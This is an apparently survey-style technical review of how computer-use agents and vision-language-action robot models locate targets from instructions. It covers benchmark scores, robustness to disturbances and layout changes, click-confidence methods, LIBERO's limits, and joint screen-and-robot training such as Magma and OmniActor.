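ScreenSpot-Pro has nearly 1,600 instructions for finding targets in high-resolution screenshots of desktop software for design, programming, science and office work. In 2025, Xie, Deng and colleagues listed OpenAI's Operator at 36.6%. By April 2026, Wang and colleagues were citing a best score of 80.5%. ConClick with ReClick scored 72.4%, which is high for a model with only about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Icons remain harder to find than text. In computer-aided design programs, GroundGUI's model found 67.5% of text targets but 40.6% of icons.

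Xie, Deng and colleagues object that few people work at such extreme resolutions. Their benchmark, OSWorld-G, has 564 instructions for ordinary 720p and 1080p screens from OSWorld. Annotators spent about half an hour on each instruction and checked difficult cases in the software itself. The tasks include matching text, recognising icons, understanding layout and performing precise operations such as placing a cursor between two characters. Many also require knowledge of software. Models generally did better when the team replaced "Open the filter function for search settings" with a description of the funnel icon and its place on the screen.

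The best recent OSWorld-G scores among these small models are 70.2% for ConClick without ReClick and 65.4% for GroundGUI, but they may not be comparable. Both start from Qwen3-VL-8B, which scores 63.3% in one set of results and 54.8% in the other. Part of that difference may come from the 54 instructions whose target isn't on the screen, which Zhang and colleagues left out of their error analysis.

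PointerBench tests still finer control, with 500 tasks each for spreadsheets, text documents and professional software. A spreadsheet task may require the model to find the border between two columns, which can be only one pixel wide. The table compares general-purpose models with two systems built for grounding. One of them, MVP, combines predictions from several views of the same screen.

| Model | Spreadsheets | Text | Professional software | Average |
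|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP | 68.4% | 34.0% | 75.4% | 59.3% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 64.2% | 25.8% | 73.6% | 54.5% |

Text editing is the clearest weakness. Fable 5 located 90.2% of words but only 70.4% of single characters, and no leading model reached 50% when it had to place the cursor immediately before, after or between words. An agent that misplaces the cursor could insert a correction into the wrong part of a contract. Icons are also difficult. In professional software, they made up 38% of the tasks but 57% of the failures.

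The scoring exaggerates the specialists' weakness on text. Of the 500 text tasks, 134 require the model to return a box, so a system that outputs only points fails all of them. Without those tasks, MVP's score rises from 34.0% to about 46%, which is still well below the scores of the leading general-purpose models.

### Grading a click by its effect

On a shopping site, a product's picture and the title below it may link to the same page. If the annotated box surrounds the title, a click on the picture counts as an error even though it does what the user wanted. Yuan, Yao and colleagues argued in *Right Click, Wrong Box* (October 2026) that a click should count as correct if it has the same effect as clicking the annotated target.

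They tested this on working copies of two web applications, the code-hosting site Gitea and the online shop Oscar. A program moves the mouse to the position the model chose, records the page, clicks, and records what happens, such as a new page address, a dialog or a visible change. It blocks any request that would change data on the server, so every click starts from the same state. It then compares the click's effect with the effect of clicking the annotated target.

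Of the clicks that the box rule rejected, about one in five on Gitea and one in three on Oscar had the right effect. Counting these clicks as correct raised accuracy by only about two points, because the models missed few boxes. The original instructions quoted the element's own text, which might have favoured duplicates. But when a language model rewrote the instructions as ordinary requests, 14.3% of the rejected clicks on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar still had the right effect.

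Most public benchmarks contain only screenshots, so nobody can carry out the clicks. For ScreenSpot-v2, Yuan and colleagues judged a sample of rejected clicks by eye, and two independent reviewers checked part of it. They accepted 6.4% of the rejected clicks overall and 14.4% on web pages, but only about 1% on mobile and desktop screens, where an action usually has a single button. Counting such clicks as correct would therefore probably change scores little on ScreenSpot-Pro, which contains only desktop software. Most of ConClick's wrong-element clicks would also still be real errors.

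The correction matters most for close comparisons. It adds 0.2 to 1.8 points to a model's ScreenSpot-v2 score, while the typical gap between a new model and its strongest predecessor of the same size is 1.15 points. GTA1-7B gained the most, which narrowed its gap with UI-Venus-1.5-8B from 2.9 to 1.7 points.

Comparing clicks by their effects can also produce errors. On Gitea, the program treated the "Delete" links for three different labels as equivalent because they opened the same confirmation dialog, even though each link would delete a different label. Rewarding equivalent clicks during training brought no stable benefit in the team's experiments with a small model.

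### Missing targets, changed layouts and interruptions

Sometimes a model should decline to click because the target is not on the screen. For example, an instruction may refer to Firefox when the screen shows only the email program Thunderbird. OSWorld-G has 54 such cases, and most of the models that Xie, Deng and colleagues tested never declined. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, declining in 21 cases (38.9%). JEDI declined in four, even though its training data included over 2.6 million examples with an absent target. GroundGUI, which also trained on such examples, declined in 12. Both teams made these examples by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. Such examples may be too easy to prepare a model for a screen that contains something similar to the target.

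Wang and colleagues varied the wording of instructions and the appearance of pages separately, and found that changes in wording reduced accuracy more. They tested three related 7-billion-parameter models on 390 steps from real websites. When the instruction identified the target by a neighbouring element, as in "click the button above 'Email'", accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points. UI-TARS-1.5, which scores 89.7% on ScreenSpot-v2, found only 35.0% of these targets. Zooming the page out to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. New styles and shuffled buttons made a statistically significant difference in only one of twelve comparisons, and smaller text made no significant difference in any.

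Individual answers were much less stable than these averages. Restyling the page changed GTA1's average accuracy by just 0.3 points on instructions that named a neighbour, but about a fifth of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. A command that used to work could therefore fail after a website is redesigned. Extra training on up to 25,000 altered screenshots made the models worse on average, although the team tried only light fine-tuning that adjusts few parameters.

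In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole tasks by adding nine ordinary disturbances, such as pop-ups, overlapping windows, accidental clicks and lost network connections, to the 369 OSWorld tasks. In the cases they examined closely, the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked on pop-ups that did not cover its target, and its clicks drifted off target after the resolution changed. If an accidental click opened a menu, the agent focused on the menu instead of the task. It kept trying when there was no network connection. To address these failures, the team used reinforcement learning in disturbed environments and gave the model a second role, checking the screen and summarising what has happened. They report improvements across the disturbances.

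Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested seven agents on 207 web and mobile tasks with and without 42 kinds of disturbance. Even when one success in three attempts was enough (pass@3), the agents completed 14% to 79% fewer tasks with the disturbances. The 79% figure is less certain than it looks, because it comes from a phone agent whose completed tasks fell from 14 to 3 out of only 35. The best web agent's success rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%.

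Timing problems, including slow loading and screens that change before the click, reduced success by 35.3%. Misleading or contradictory content reduced it by 26.7%, unexpected responses to clicks by 23.1%, and purely visual changes by 16.0%. Much of the loss therefore comes from problems that better vision alone would not solve. Disturbances also made agents less safe. The share of attempts in which Anthropic's computer-use agent avoided unsafe actions and consequences fell from 98.6% to 78.6%.

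Agents that clicked by coordinates tended to lose less performance from visual changes than several agents that selected elements from a structured list. Wu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because the agents differed in many other ways. Still, it suggests that access to a page's code does not guarantee robustness.

### Confidence in a click

An agent could avoid some wrong clicks by stopping when it is unsure. *SafeGround* estimates uncertainty by having a model predict the same target several times and measuring how widely the answers spread. Developers use examples with known answers to set an uncertainty threshold that limits the share of wrong clicks among those the agent carries out. Cases above the threshold can go to another model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, this method controlled the error rate and improved the accuracy of the combined system. The limit on wrong clicks is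 guaranteed only if new screens resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

HyperClick, the method in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trains a model to state its confidence along with the coordinates of its click. The model earns one reward for a correct click and another for stating a confidence close to a target value, which is high around the right element and low elsewhere. This training improved accuracy and made the model's confidence match its results more closely. When the researchers forced the model to consider other positions on the screen, its confidence stayed low in irrelevant regions.

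Confidence training therefore seems to help with single clicks. The plausible distractors that ConClick's analysis found are probably harder to handle. If a model repeatedly chooses the same wrong button, its answers will be close together, so *SafeGround*'s measure of spread will be low. A stated confidence also prevents harm only if the program using the model acts on it, for example by asking the user before it clicks "Pay now".

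### How much better clicks improve whole tasks

The clearest evidence comes from Xie, Deng and colleagues, who changed the grounding model, which locates targets on the screen, while GPT-4o planned every step. GPT-4o completed 5.0% of OSWorld tasks when it also located the targets itself, and 22.7% within 15 steps when JEDI-7B located them. The often-quoted increase from 5% to 27% is partly due to allowing 100 steps.

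Further improvements in grounding added much less. JEDI-7B is about three points more accurate than the smaller JEDI-3B on each of ScreenSpot-v2, ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G. On whole OSWorld tasks, the two reached 22.7% and 22.4%, a difference within the variation between runs, and on a similar set of Windows tasks, 30.2% and 29.1%. Better grounding helps an agent a great deal when it can hardly hit its targets, but once it hits them more often, its planning seems to limit it more.

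Published scores can overstate the effect of grounding when the planner changes as well. Wang and colleagues list UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 64.2% on OSWorld-G and 27.4% on OSWorld, and GTA1-7B at 67.7% and 45.2%. GTA1 used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as its planner, so the 18-point gain in completed tasks should not be credited to the 3.5-point gain in grounding. Wrong clicks and other execution errors caused only a small share of the genuine failures that Dong and colleagues analysed. OSWorld 2.0, a successor benchmark, also found that basic control is no longer the main cause of failure.

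## Connecting words to objects and movements in robots

A robot told to "put the cup in the sink" has to find the cup, much as a computer-use agent has to find a field on a form. But a room has no list of objects and their positions, and the robot must also work out how to move its hand. In a VLA, one network usually both finds the object and chooses the movement, so a grounding error appears as a hand reaching for the wrong object.

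### Inside a VLA

In OpenVLA, as described in *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an image encoder with 600 million parameters turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers describing its content. A small network converts these lists into the format of word tokens, and a language model with 7 billion parameters processes them together with the instruction. Attention can link the word "cup" to the patches that contain a cup. An action generator then turns the language model's output into movement.

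The patches are coarse. *See What Matters* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches. If the camera's view is one metre wide, each patch covers about six centimetres of that width, so a cup's handle may be split between two patches. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that an instruction has a few dozen tokens while the images have hundreds or thousands, which could weaken the influence of the words.

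### Generating the movement

OpenVLA's discrete action tokens limit its precision, because the model cannot choose a value between two of its 256 bins. They also make it slow, because the model produces them one at a time. At seven tokens per movement, a block of ten movements would take 70 tokens. The FAST method reduces that number by describing the whole block as a mixture of slow and fast changes, most of which are close to zero in a smooth movement.

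OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant, quickly outputs a whole block of movements at once, as ordinary numbers rather than bins. Training minimises the average absolute difference from the demonstrated movements, which can fail when there are two good answers. Suppose half the demonstrations pass ten centimetres to the left of a bottle and half pass ten centimetres to the right. Every path between those two, including the one that hits the bottle, has the same average error of ten centimetres.

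Flow matching handles this case better because it starts from random numbers. During training, developers mix a demonstrated block of movements A with random noise ε:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). The generator receives the mixture, along with the image and instruction, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, v = A − ε. If the demonstrated displacement is 10 millimetres and the noise is −2, the mixture at τ = 0.5 is 4 and the direction is 12. Following that direction for the remaining half of the path adds 6 and gives 10. In use, the generator starts from fresh noise and takes several small steps, and the starting noise determines whether the movement goes left or right of the bottle.

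Diffusion also removes noise over several steps, but the path from noise to movement need not be a straight line. Both methods produce continuous values without bins. They run the generator several times for each block, and the same image can lead to different movements on different runs.

Repeated passes don't necessarily make a robot slow. Feng and colleagues compared average completion times for simulated tasks on the same graphics card. OpenVLA took 26.1 seconds and OpenVLA-OFT took 17.4. CogACT, which uses diffusion, took 13.8 seconds, and Physical Intelligence's π0, which uses flow matching, took 8.2. π0 runs its repeated passes in a small separate module. The models also differ in size and in how many movements they execute before generating more, so these times don't isolate the effect of how they generate movements.

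### Marking the target before the hand moves

Some systems produce an intermediate result that ties the instruction to a place, such as a box around a cup, a point on its handle, or a path on the image for the hand to follow, like the traces used to train the model Magma. Other systems add a depth map or a 3D map, or write out their reasoning, such as "the cup is behind the plate, so reach over it". A person or a program can check a box or a point before the arm moves much more easily than they can check the numbers inside a network.

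To draw boxes around objects, developers can use a detector that accepts any object name. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (Khan, Waheed and Moon, 2025) gives the example of OWL-ViT, which can locate a spatula in the camera image even if it has never seen that particular one. The paper also describes SayCan, an earlier system built on affordances (what a robot can do with an object and where). SayCan's language model proposes actions such as "pick up the sponge", and a second model estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at each one in its current situation. This lets the system reject a sensible plan that the robot can't carry out.

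Feng and colleagues' method, GridS, selects points inside the image encoder. A small network predicts the coordinates of 16 points, and the program blends the features of the four nearest patches at each one. The rest of the model processes 16 image tokens instead of 256. Training moves the points to wherever they most reduce the error in the predicted movements. On simulated tasks, π0's success rate rose from 94.4% to 96.0%, while computation fell by 76%. On a real robot, the team reports a 22.2% gain in success over the model SmolVLA, and 28.6% in conditions outside the training data. However, GridS chooses its points from the image alone, so the later parts of the model still have to use the instruction to decide between two cups.

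ABot-M0 combines image and language features with three-dimensional information from VGGT, a network that estimates the geometry of a scene. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained and tested ABot-M0 with several language models but kept VGGT in every version, so their results don't show how much VGGT helps.

A robot model can find the target and still fail to reach it if its action generator doesn't use the target's location. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes two routes from instruction to movement. The model can use the words to find the object in the image and move the hand there, or it can go directly from the words to a familiar movement, which fails once someone has moved the object. The paper proposes strengthening the first route and suppressing the second while the model generates its movement.

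### What a high score on LIBERO means

Most of the evidence on robot grounding comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Its four main suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each. One task is to put a bowl on a plate, and a longer one is to put both moka pots on the stove. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported LIBERO results, according to Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*

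Developers normally adapt their model on demonstrations of the same tasks they will test it on. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects and surroundings stay the same between demonstrations and test, and only the starting positions change slightly. A model can therefore do well by repeating what it learned for each scene.

Jiang and colleagues tested a deliberately simple model on LIBERO. It had about 90 million parameters, no language encoder and no large-scale robot training, and it received only a task number instead of an instruction. It still scored 99.0% on the Spatial suite, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. A high LIBERO score is therefore no evidence that a model understands instructions, though a model that does understand them will also score well.

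### Moving the camera, the arm and the objects

Fei and colleagues tested ten models on LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of change: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of the objects. Their most quoted finding is that success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the camera or starting pose. Some of the camera changes were larger than "modest" suggests, placing the camera up to twice as far away or moving it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees.

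The size of the drop also varied between models. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a new camera viewpoint and to 6.6% with a new starting pose, while OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2%. Averaged over the ten models, success fell by about 62 percentage points for camera viewpoint, 60 for starting pose, 40 for image noise, 30 each for layout and lighting, 25 for wording and 23 for background. When the team applied two changes together to OpenVLA-OFT, success fell more than expected from their separate effects.

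Much of OpenVLA-OFT's advantage came from a second camera, which is mounted on the robot's wrist and moves with the hand. A version without this camera scored 16.8% when the external camera moved. The wrist camera also helps explain why lighting mattered little to some models. Three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts when the external image was replaced with a black frame, but success fell almost to zero when both images were black.

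How a model generates actions may also matter. π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that produces compressed tokens instead of continuous movements, did worse than π0 on the original tasks (85.5% against 94.2%) but much better with a new camera viewpoint (66.4% against 15.8%), so producing continuous movements evidently doesn't protect a model from a change of view.

Several models performed well with extra objects on the table but poorly when the target was in a new position. They had apparently learned where the target usually was rather than how to find it.

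### Models that ignore the instruction

Rewording the instruction did little harm to OpenVLA-OFT. To test whether this was because the model understood language well, Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, and its success on the Object suite hardly changed. They then changed the goal, for example asking for the tomato sauce when the original task was to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually carried out the original task.

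Fang and colleagues repeated the blank-instruction test with three models:

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0 | Given | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
| π0 | Removed | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
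| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

The two teams agree about OpenVLA-OFT on Object but not on the other suites. Fei and colleagues saw a substantial loss only on Long, whereas Fang and colleagues found by far the largest loss on Goal. The Goal result makes sense because all ten Goal tasks use the same scene. A robot that always performed the same task would succeed 10% of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

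These models therefore do use the instruction when the scene alone doesn't identify the task. But they may use it only to select a movement they have already learned, as Jiang and colleagues' model did with its task numbers.

To test this further, Fang and colleagues gave the models new instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. π0.5 touched the object named in the new instruction in 30.8% of attempts and completed the new task in 13.2%, but it still completed the old training task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT touched the right object in only 4.7% of attempts. When the team removed the object used in the training task from a set of these scenes, average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%. This suggests the familiar object had distracted the models from some instructions they could otherwise follow.

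### Why one task per scene can teach this

Fang and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) × P(l | a, o)

The left side is the probability of action a given the image o and the instruction l. The first factor on the right is how likely the action is given the image alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. If every demonstration in a scene has the same instruction, the second factor doesn't help choose among the demonstrated actions. The model can then imitate the demonstrations perfectly by learning only the first factor, without using the instruction.

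Suppose instead that half the demonstrations in a scene pick up the soup on the left and half pick up the sauce on the right. When the arm has to turn left or right, a model that ignores the words can do no better than give each direction a probability of one half. Its average training loss at that step is then −log(½), or about 0.69, while a model that uses the words can bring the loss close to zero. With one task per scene, both models can reach zero, so training doesn't favor using the words. Even with two tasks, it may favor using them only briefly, because once the hand is over the soup, the image shows which task is under way.

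The problem also occurs outside LIBERO. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that received only images during training succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image usually determined the task.

### Missing objects, blocked cameras and false signals

Zhou and colleagues changed LIBERO's objects, positions, instructions and surroundings, and found that models scoring above 90% on the original tasks sometimes fell to 0%. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they instead replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still picked up the bottle. π0.5 did somewhat better than the other models. When the researchers moved objects in the Goal suite, it succeeded in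 38% of attempts, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

Jiang and colleagues caution that such changes put the models outside the conditions they trained in. A fall in scores may therefore reflect limited ability to generalise rather than memorisation of the test. When the researchers drew new starting positions from LIBERO's original range, three models' scores moved by less than one point. The distinction matters little to a buyer, since kitchen objects rarely stay within a benchmark's range. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the official test as having 200 attempts for each suite and kind of change, so sampling error makes a score near 50% uncertain by about seven points either way.

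In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to faults in the robot itself, such as a wrong reading of the hand's position or a delayed command. They tested seven policies with 22 perturbations at three strengths, making 93,800 attempts in total, including unperturbed ones. The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of attempts on the original tasks but only 40% to 63% with perturbations. π0.5 did best, but its success rate still fell from 97.0% to 62.7%.

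Blocking part of the camera image reduced success the most. On average, the models kept only 33% of their original success, compared with 39% when the reported position of the hand was wrong and 78% when there were extra objects on the table. Some weaknesses affected only certain models. UniVLA kept just 2% of its success when the image had motion blur. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction nearly eliminated success for AVA-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT, even though OpenVLA-OFT can do many tasks without an instruction. The other five models kept 60% to 73% of their success with the added clause.

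The overall averages depend on the choice of tests, since ten of the 22 perturbations affect vision. The shared settings may also have disadvantaged some models. For example, UniVLA scored 79% on the original tasks here but 95.2% in Fei and colleagues' tests.

### Newer models and wider training data

The tested models may have seen too little variety. To address this, Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful trajectories with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, noise, wording and extra objects. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues reported that an ABot-M0 model trained only on the ordinary LIBERO tasks scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on the 10,030 altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus. The table compares success on those altered tasks.

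| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT before extra training | OpenVLA-OFT after | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% | 65.7% |
| Starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% | 60.8% |
| Wording | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
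| All | 53.6% | 67.9% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Newer models perform much better on altered tasks. ABot-M0 handles a new starting pose twice as well as the retrained OpenVLA-OFT, even without training on altered scenes. It still fails one altered task in five, compared with about one in 31 on the original benchmark. It attempted each altered task only once, so the result doesn't show how consistently it would succeed.

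Extra data helped most where it resembled the test. Success with a new viewpoint rose by 37 points, but the added camera views differed from the test views by only five degrees. Success with new starting poses, which the extra data did not include, rose by less than nine points. Scores on reworded instructions are also weak evidence of whether a model follows instructions, since a model that ignores them can score well when the task stays the same.

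Co-training, which means training on images and text along with robot data, has a mixed record. Physical Intelligence used it for π0.5, which led the LIBERO-MOR comparison. But when Fang and colleagues gave new instructions in familiar scenes, π0.5 touched the named object only slightly more often than the older π0 (30.8% against 28.8%). In the suite of these tests that asked for background objects, π0.5 did much worse than π0 (39.3% against 70.9%). Both models had been adapted to LIBERO, and this narrow final training may have undone some of the benefit of co-training.

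Evidence from real robots is more encouraging. Broader training data helped RT-2 place objects on unfamiliar icons and helped Figure's robots complete more chores in unfamiliar homes. But neither result shows whether a robot would follow a new instruction in a scene where it was trained on a different task.

Fang and colleagues did address that problem on real robots, with a method that leaves the original model unchanged. It computes one movement with the instruction and another from the image alone, then exaggerates the difference:

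a = a_image + ω(a_instruction − a_image)

Suppose the hand would move four centimetres left, towards the familiar soup, based on the image alone, but only one centimetre left with the instruction added. The instruction has shifted the movement three centimetres to the right. With ω = 2, the method doubles that shift, so the hand moves two centimetres right, towards the sauce. With a separately trained image-only model, the method raised the rate of touching the right object on real robots by an average of 9.4 percentage points and task success by 17.2 percentage points. In simulation, the same method raised π0.5's rate of touching the right object from 30.8% to 46.3%, so π0.5 still missed the named object in more than half of its attempts.

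## Training one model for screens and robots

Training one model to use computers and control robots could improve the skills both tasks share, such as finding the target an instruction refers to. But clicks and hand movements are very different outputs, so learning one could interfere with learning the other.

Developers have a practical reason to try training one model for both screens and robots, because robot data take a lot of time and labor to collect. For *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) needed 14 people and one month to record 335 hours of people playing computer games. A robot dataset of comparable size took one year and 50 people at 13 institutions.

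*Magma* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft Research model that operates websites and phone apps and also controls robot arms. The model has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 39 million samples, including 2.7 million screenshots, 9.4 million robot images with instructions and actions, and over 25 million samples from videos, many of which show people doing everyday tasks such as cooking. It writes the position of a click as text and, like OpenVLA, writes a robot movement as action tokens.

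### Numbered marks and predicted paths

Set-of-Mark, the technique of drawing numbered boxes on a screenshot, began as a way to help existing models choose a target. Yang, Tan and colleagues used it in training. On both screenshots and robot images, their model learns to output the number of the right mark along with its coordinates. The marks on a screenshot are boxes around buttons and fields, whose positions come from the page's code or from Android's own list of elements. The marks on a robot image are numbered points on the arm or on objects.

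Trace-of-Mark adds movement by training the model to also predict where the chosen marks will be in each of the following frames. In one training example, a robot has to move an orange towards a can, and the answer for one mark begins (228, 128), (218, 112), (212, 97), on a grid with 256 positions along each axis. Predicting coordinates like these takes far fewer tokens than predicting the complete future images.

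Traces are valuable mainly because they make ordinary videos useful for training. A cooking video contains no record of motor commands, but the path of the cook's hand can stand in for them. The team did not use traces on screen data because successive screenshots have no continuous movement to follow.

### Extracting the paths from video

The training videos come without marks, so a program has to produce them:

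1. It cuts each video into clips at scene changes and discards clips that don't match their text description.
2. CoTracker, a model that follows points through a video, tracks a grid of 15 by 15 points.
3. If the whole picture moves, the program estimates the camera's motion and removes it from the paths.
4. It separates moving points from still ones by their average movement between frames.
5. It groups the moving points into at most five clusters and the still points into twice as many, then picks points at random from each cluster. These become the numbered marks on the first frame, and the paths of the moving ones become the answers.

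The third step matters because people filmed many of the videos with head-mounted cameras. If the camera turns, the table might shift ten pixels to the left in the picture while the cook's hand shifts only four. Without a correction, the program would treat the table as the faster-moving object. After the program subtracts the ten-pixel shift from both, the table is still and the hand has moved six pixels to the right.

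The program makes this correction with a homography, a 3-by-3 matrix that maps positions in one view to positions in another. The mapping is exact only if the scene is flat or the camera rotates without moving from its position, so a person who walks past a nearby shelf can still leave some false movement in the data.

Yang, Tan and colleagues checked the paths on 1,320 clips in which people had drawn boxes around objects. Of the points that started inside a box, 89% were still inside it one second later. This tests whether the tracker stays on an object, but not whether the object's movement was related to the task.

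### What happened when the team mixed the data

The team trained several versions of Magma to see what each component contributed. ScreenSpot tests whether a model can find elements on a screen. One VisualWebBench test involves locating a described element on a web page, and another involves choosing the element that carries out an instruction. Bridge and Google Robot are sets of simulated robot tasks. All figures are percentages.

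| Training data | Marks and traces | ScreenSpot | Locate web element | Choose web action | Bridge | Google Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | No | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.3 | – | – |
| Robots only | No | – | – | – | 22.2 | 35.7 |
| Screens and robots | No | 56.2 | 89.1 | 21.4 | 17.5 | 31.5 |
| All data, including video | No | 57.4 | 90.1 | 25.2 | 17.7 | 37.5 |
| All data, including video | Yes | 61.4 | 96.3 | 71.8 | 35.4 | 52.3 |

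Simply mixing screen and robot data lowered success on both sets of robot tasks. On screens, the mixed model became much better at locating a described element but much worse at choosing the right element for an instruction. Yang, Tan and colleagues conclude that mixing hurt both domains, but the screen results only partly support this.

Adding videos with only their text descriptions changed little. Adding marks and traces to the same data doubled success on Bridge and raised it by about 15 points on Google Robot. The final model also outperformed the robot-only version by 13.2 and 16.6 points.

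### What the improvement proves

The complete recipe worked better than training on the same data without marks. The comparison doesn't show whether screen data helps a robot, because it includes no model trained with marks and traces on robot data alone.

The 25 million video samples could account for much of the gain. Without traces, they teach the model what people are doing but not how their hands move, so adding traces gives it many more examples of movement. Magma might therefore have controlled robots just as well if it had been trained on robot data and videos with traces, without any screenshots.

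The team also switched marks and traces on together, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. For the screen tests, Set-of-Mark is the more likely cause, since the screen data had no traces. But traces in the videos and robot data could have helped indirectly.

*TraceVLA* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that traces can be useful without screen data. The researchers adapted OpenVLA with 150,000 robot trajectories and drew the path of earlier movement on the image the model received. They report a 10% improvement over OpenVLA across 137 simulated configurations and 3.5 times its performance on four tasks with a physical arm. This is only indirect evidence about Magma, because TraceVLA receives past paths as input, while Magma learns to predict future ones.

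All of Magma's scores are also average success rates, so they don't measure consistency or safety. On the simulated Google Robot tasks, the best version failed nearly half of its attempts. With a physical arm, Magma outperformed OpenVLA, but the team ran only ten trials per task. The team recommends that researchers keep a person in control of every screen action and use the robot only in an enclosure like those in the training data.

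### Sharing only part of the network

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *OmniActor*, found the same interference and tried to avoid it by changing the network. They began by training one copy of the model Qwen2-VL on screen data and another on robot data. For each part of the network, they then recorded how training had changed its parameters, as a list of numbers d, and compared the two lists:

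similarity = (d_screen · d_robot) / (‖d_screen‖ × ‖d_robot‖)

A value of 1 means that both kinds of training changed the parameters in the same direction, 0 means that the changes were unrelated, and a negative value means that they went in opposing directions. Similarity was much higher in the early layers than in the later ones. This makes sense if the early layers mainly interpret the image and instruction while the later layers prepare the action.

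OmniActor therefore uses the same first eight layers for screens and robots, and separate later layers for each. The table compares this design with the alternatives. LIBERO-90 consists of 90 simulated robot tasks. The other three tests grade individual steps in phone apps. AndroidControl-Low is easier than AndroidControl-High because the model gets a description of each step.

| Training | LIBERO-90 | AndroidControl-Low | AndroidControl-High | GUI-Odyssey |
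|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | – | 89.4% | 73.8% | 63.0% |
| Robots only | 63.4% | – | – | – |
| Both, all layers shared | 50.5% | 85.3% | 64.7% | 60.8% |
| Both, almost everything separate | 59.5% | 86.3% | 75.4% | 63.9% |
| Both, first eight layers shared | 69.5% | 86.4% | 77.5% | 66.0% |

Full sharing lowered the robot score by 12.9 points and also lowered every screen score. With only the early layers shared, the model did better than the specialists on three of the four tests but scored three points below the screen specialist on AndroidControl-Low.

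This is better evidence for sharing than Magma's results, because the team compared the combined model with specialists built on the same base. But the size of the benefit is uncertain. The version with almost everything separate should perform much like two specialists, yet it scored 3.9 points below the robot specialist. Something other than sharing, such as the training schedule or random variation in training, can evidently change scores by several points. The three-point gain on GUI-Odyssey could also be chance, since that test sampled only 800 steps.

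OmniActor also requires each task to be identified in advance as a screen task or a robot task, because it uses different later layers for each. This is easy for a robot arm in a factory, but it would be harder for a household robot that has to read a recipe on a tablet, tap the screen and then pick up a pan.

### From computer games to robot arms

Choi and colleagues used computer data only as preparation for robot training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to predict the key presses and mouse movements of people playing computer games, then adapted it to robots. They chose games over office software because games are varied and raise fewer privacy problems. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether training on spreadsheet work would help a robot.

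To get more data, they trained a second model to infer a player's actions from video. This model receives images of the screen from before each action and from a tenth of a second after it, which makes the task much easier. Its accuracy on key presses was 73% with the later image and 39% without it. They used the model to label 1,055 hours of gameplay from YouTube.

Training on 259 hours of human recordings raised success on LIBERO's four main suites from 84.8% to 96.6%. More than four fifths of that gain came from the Long suite, where success rose from 54.2% to 93.6%. Adding the YouTube data reduced the overall score to 92.2%. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects depends more on precise human examples than on the amount of data.

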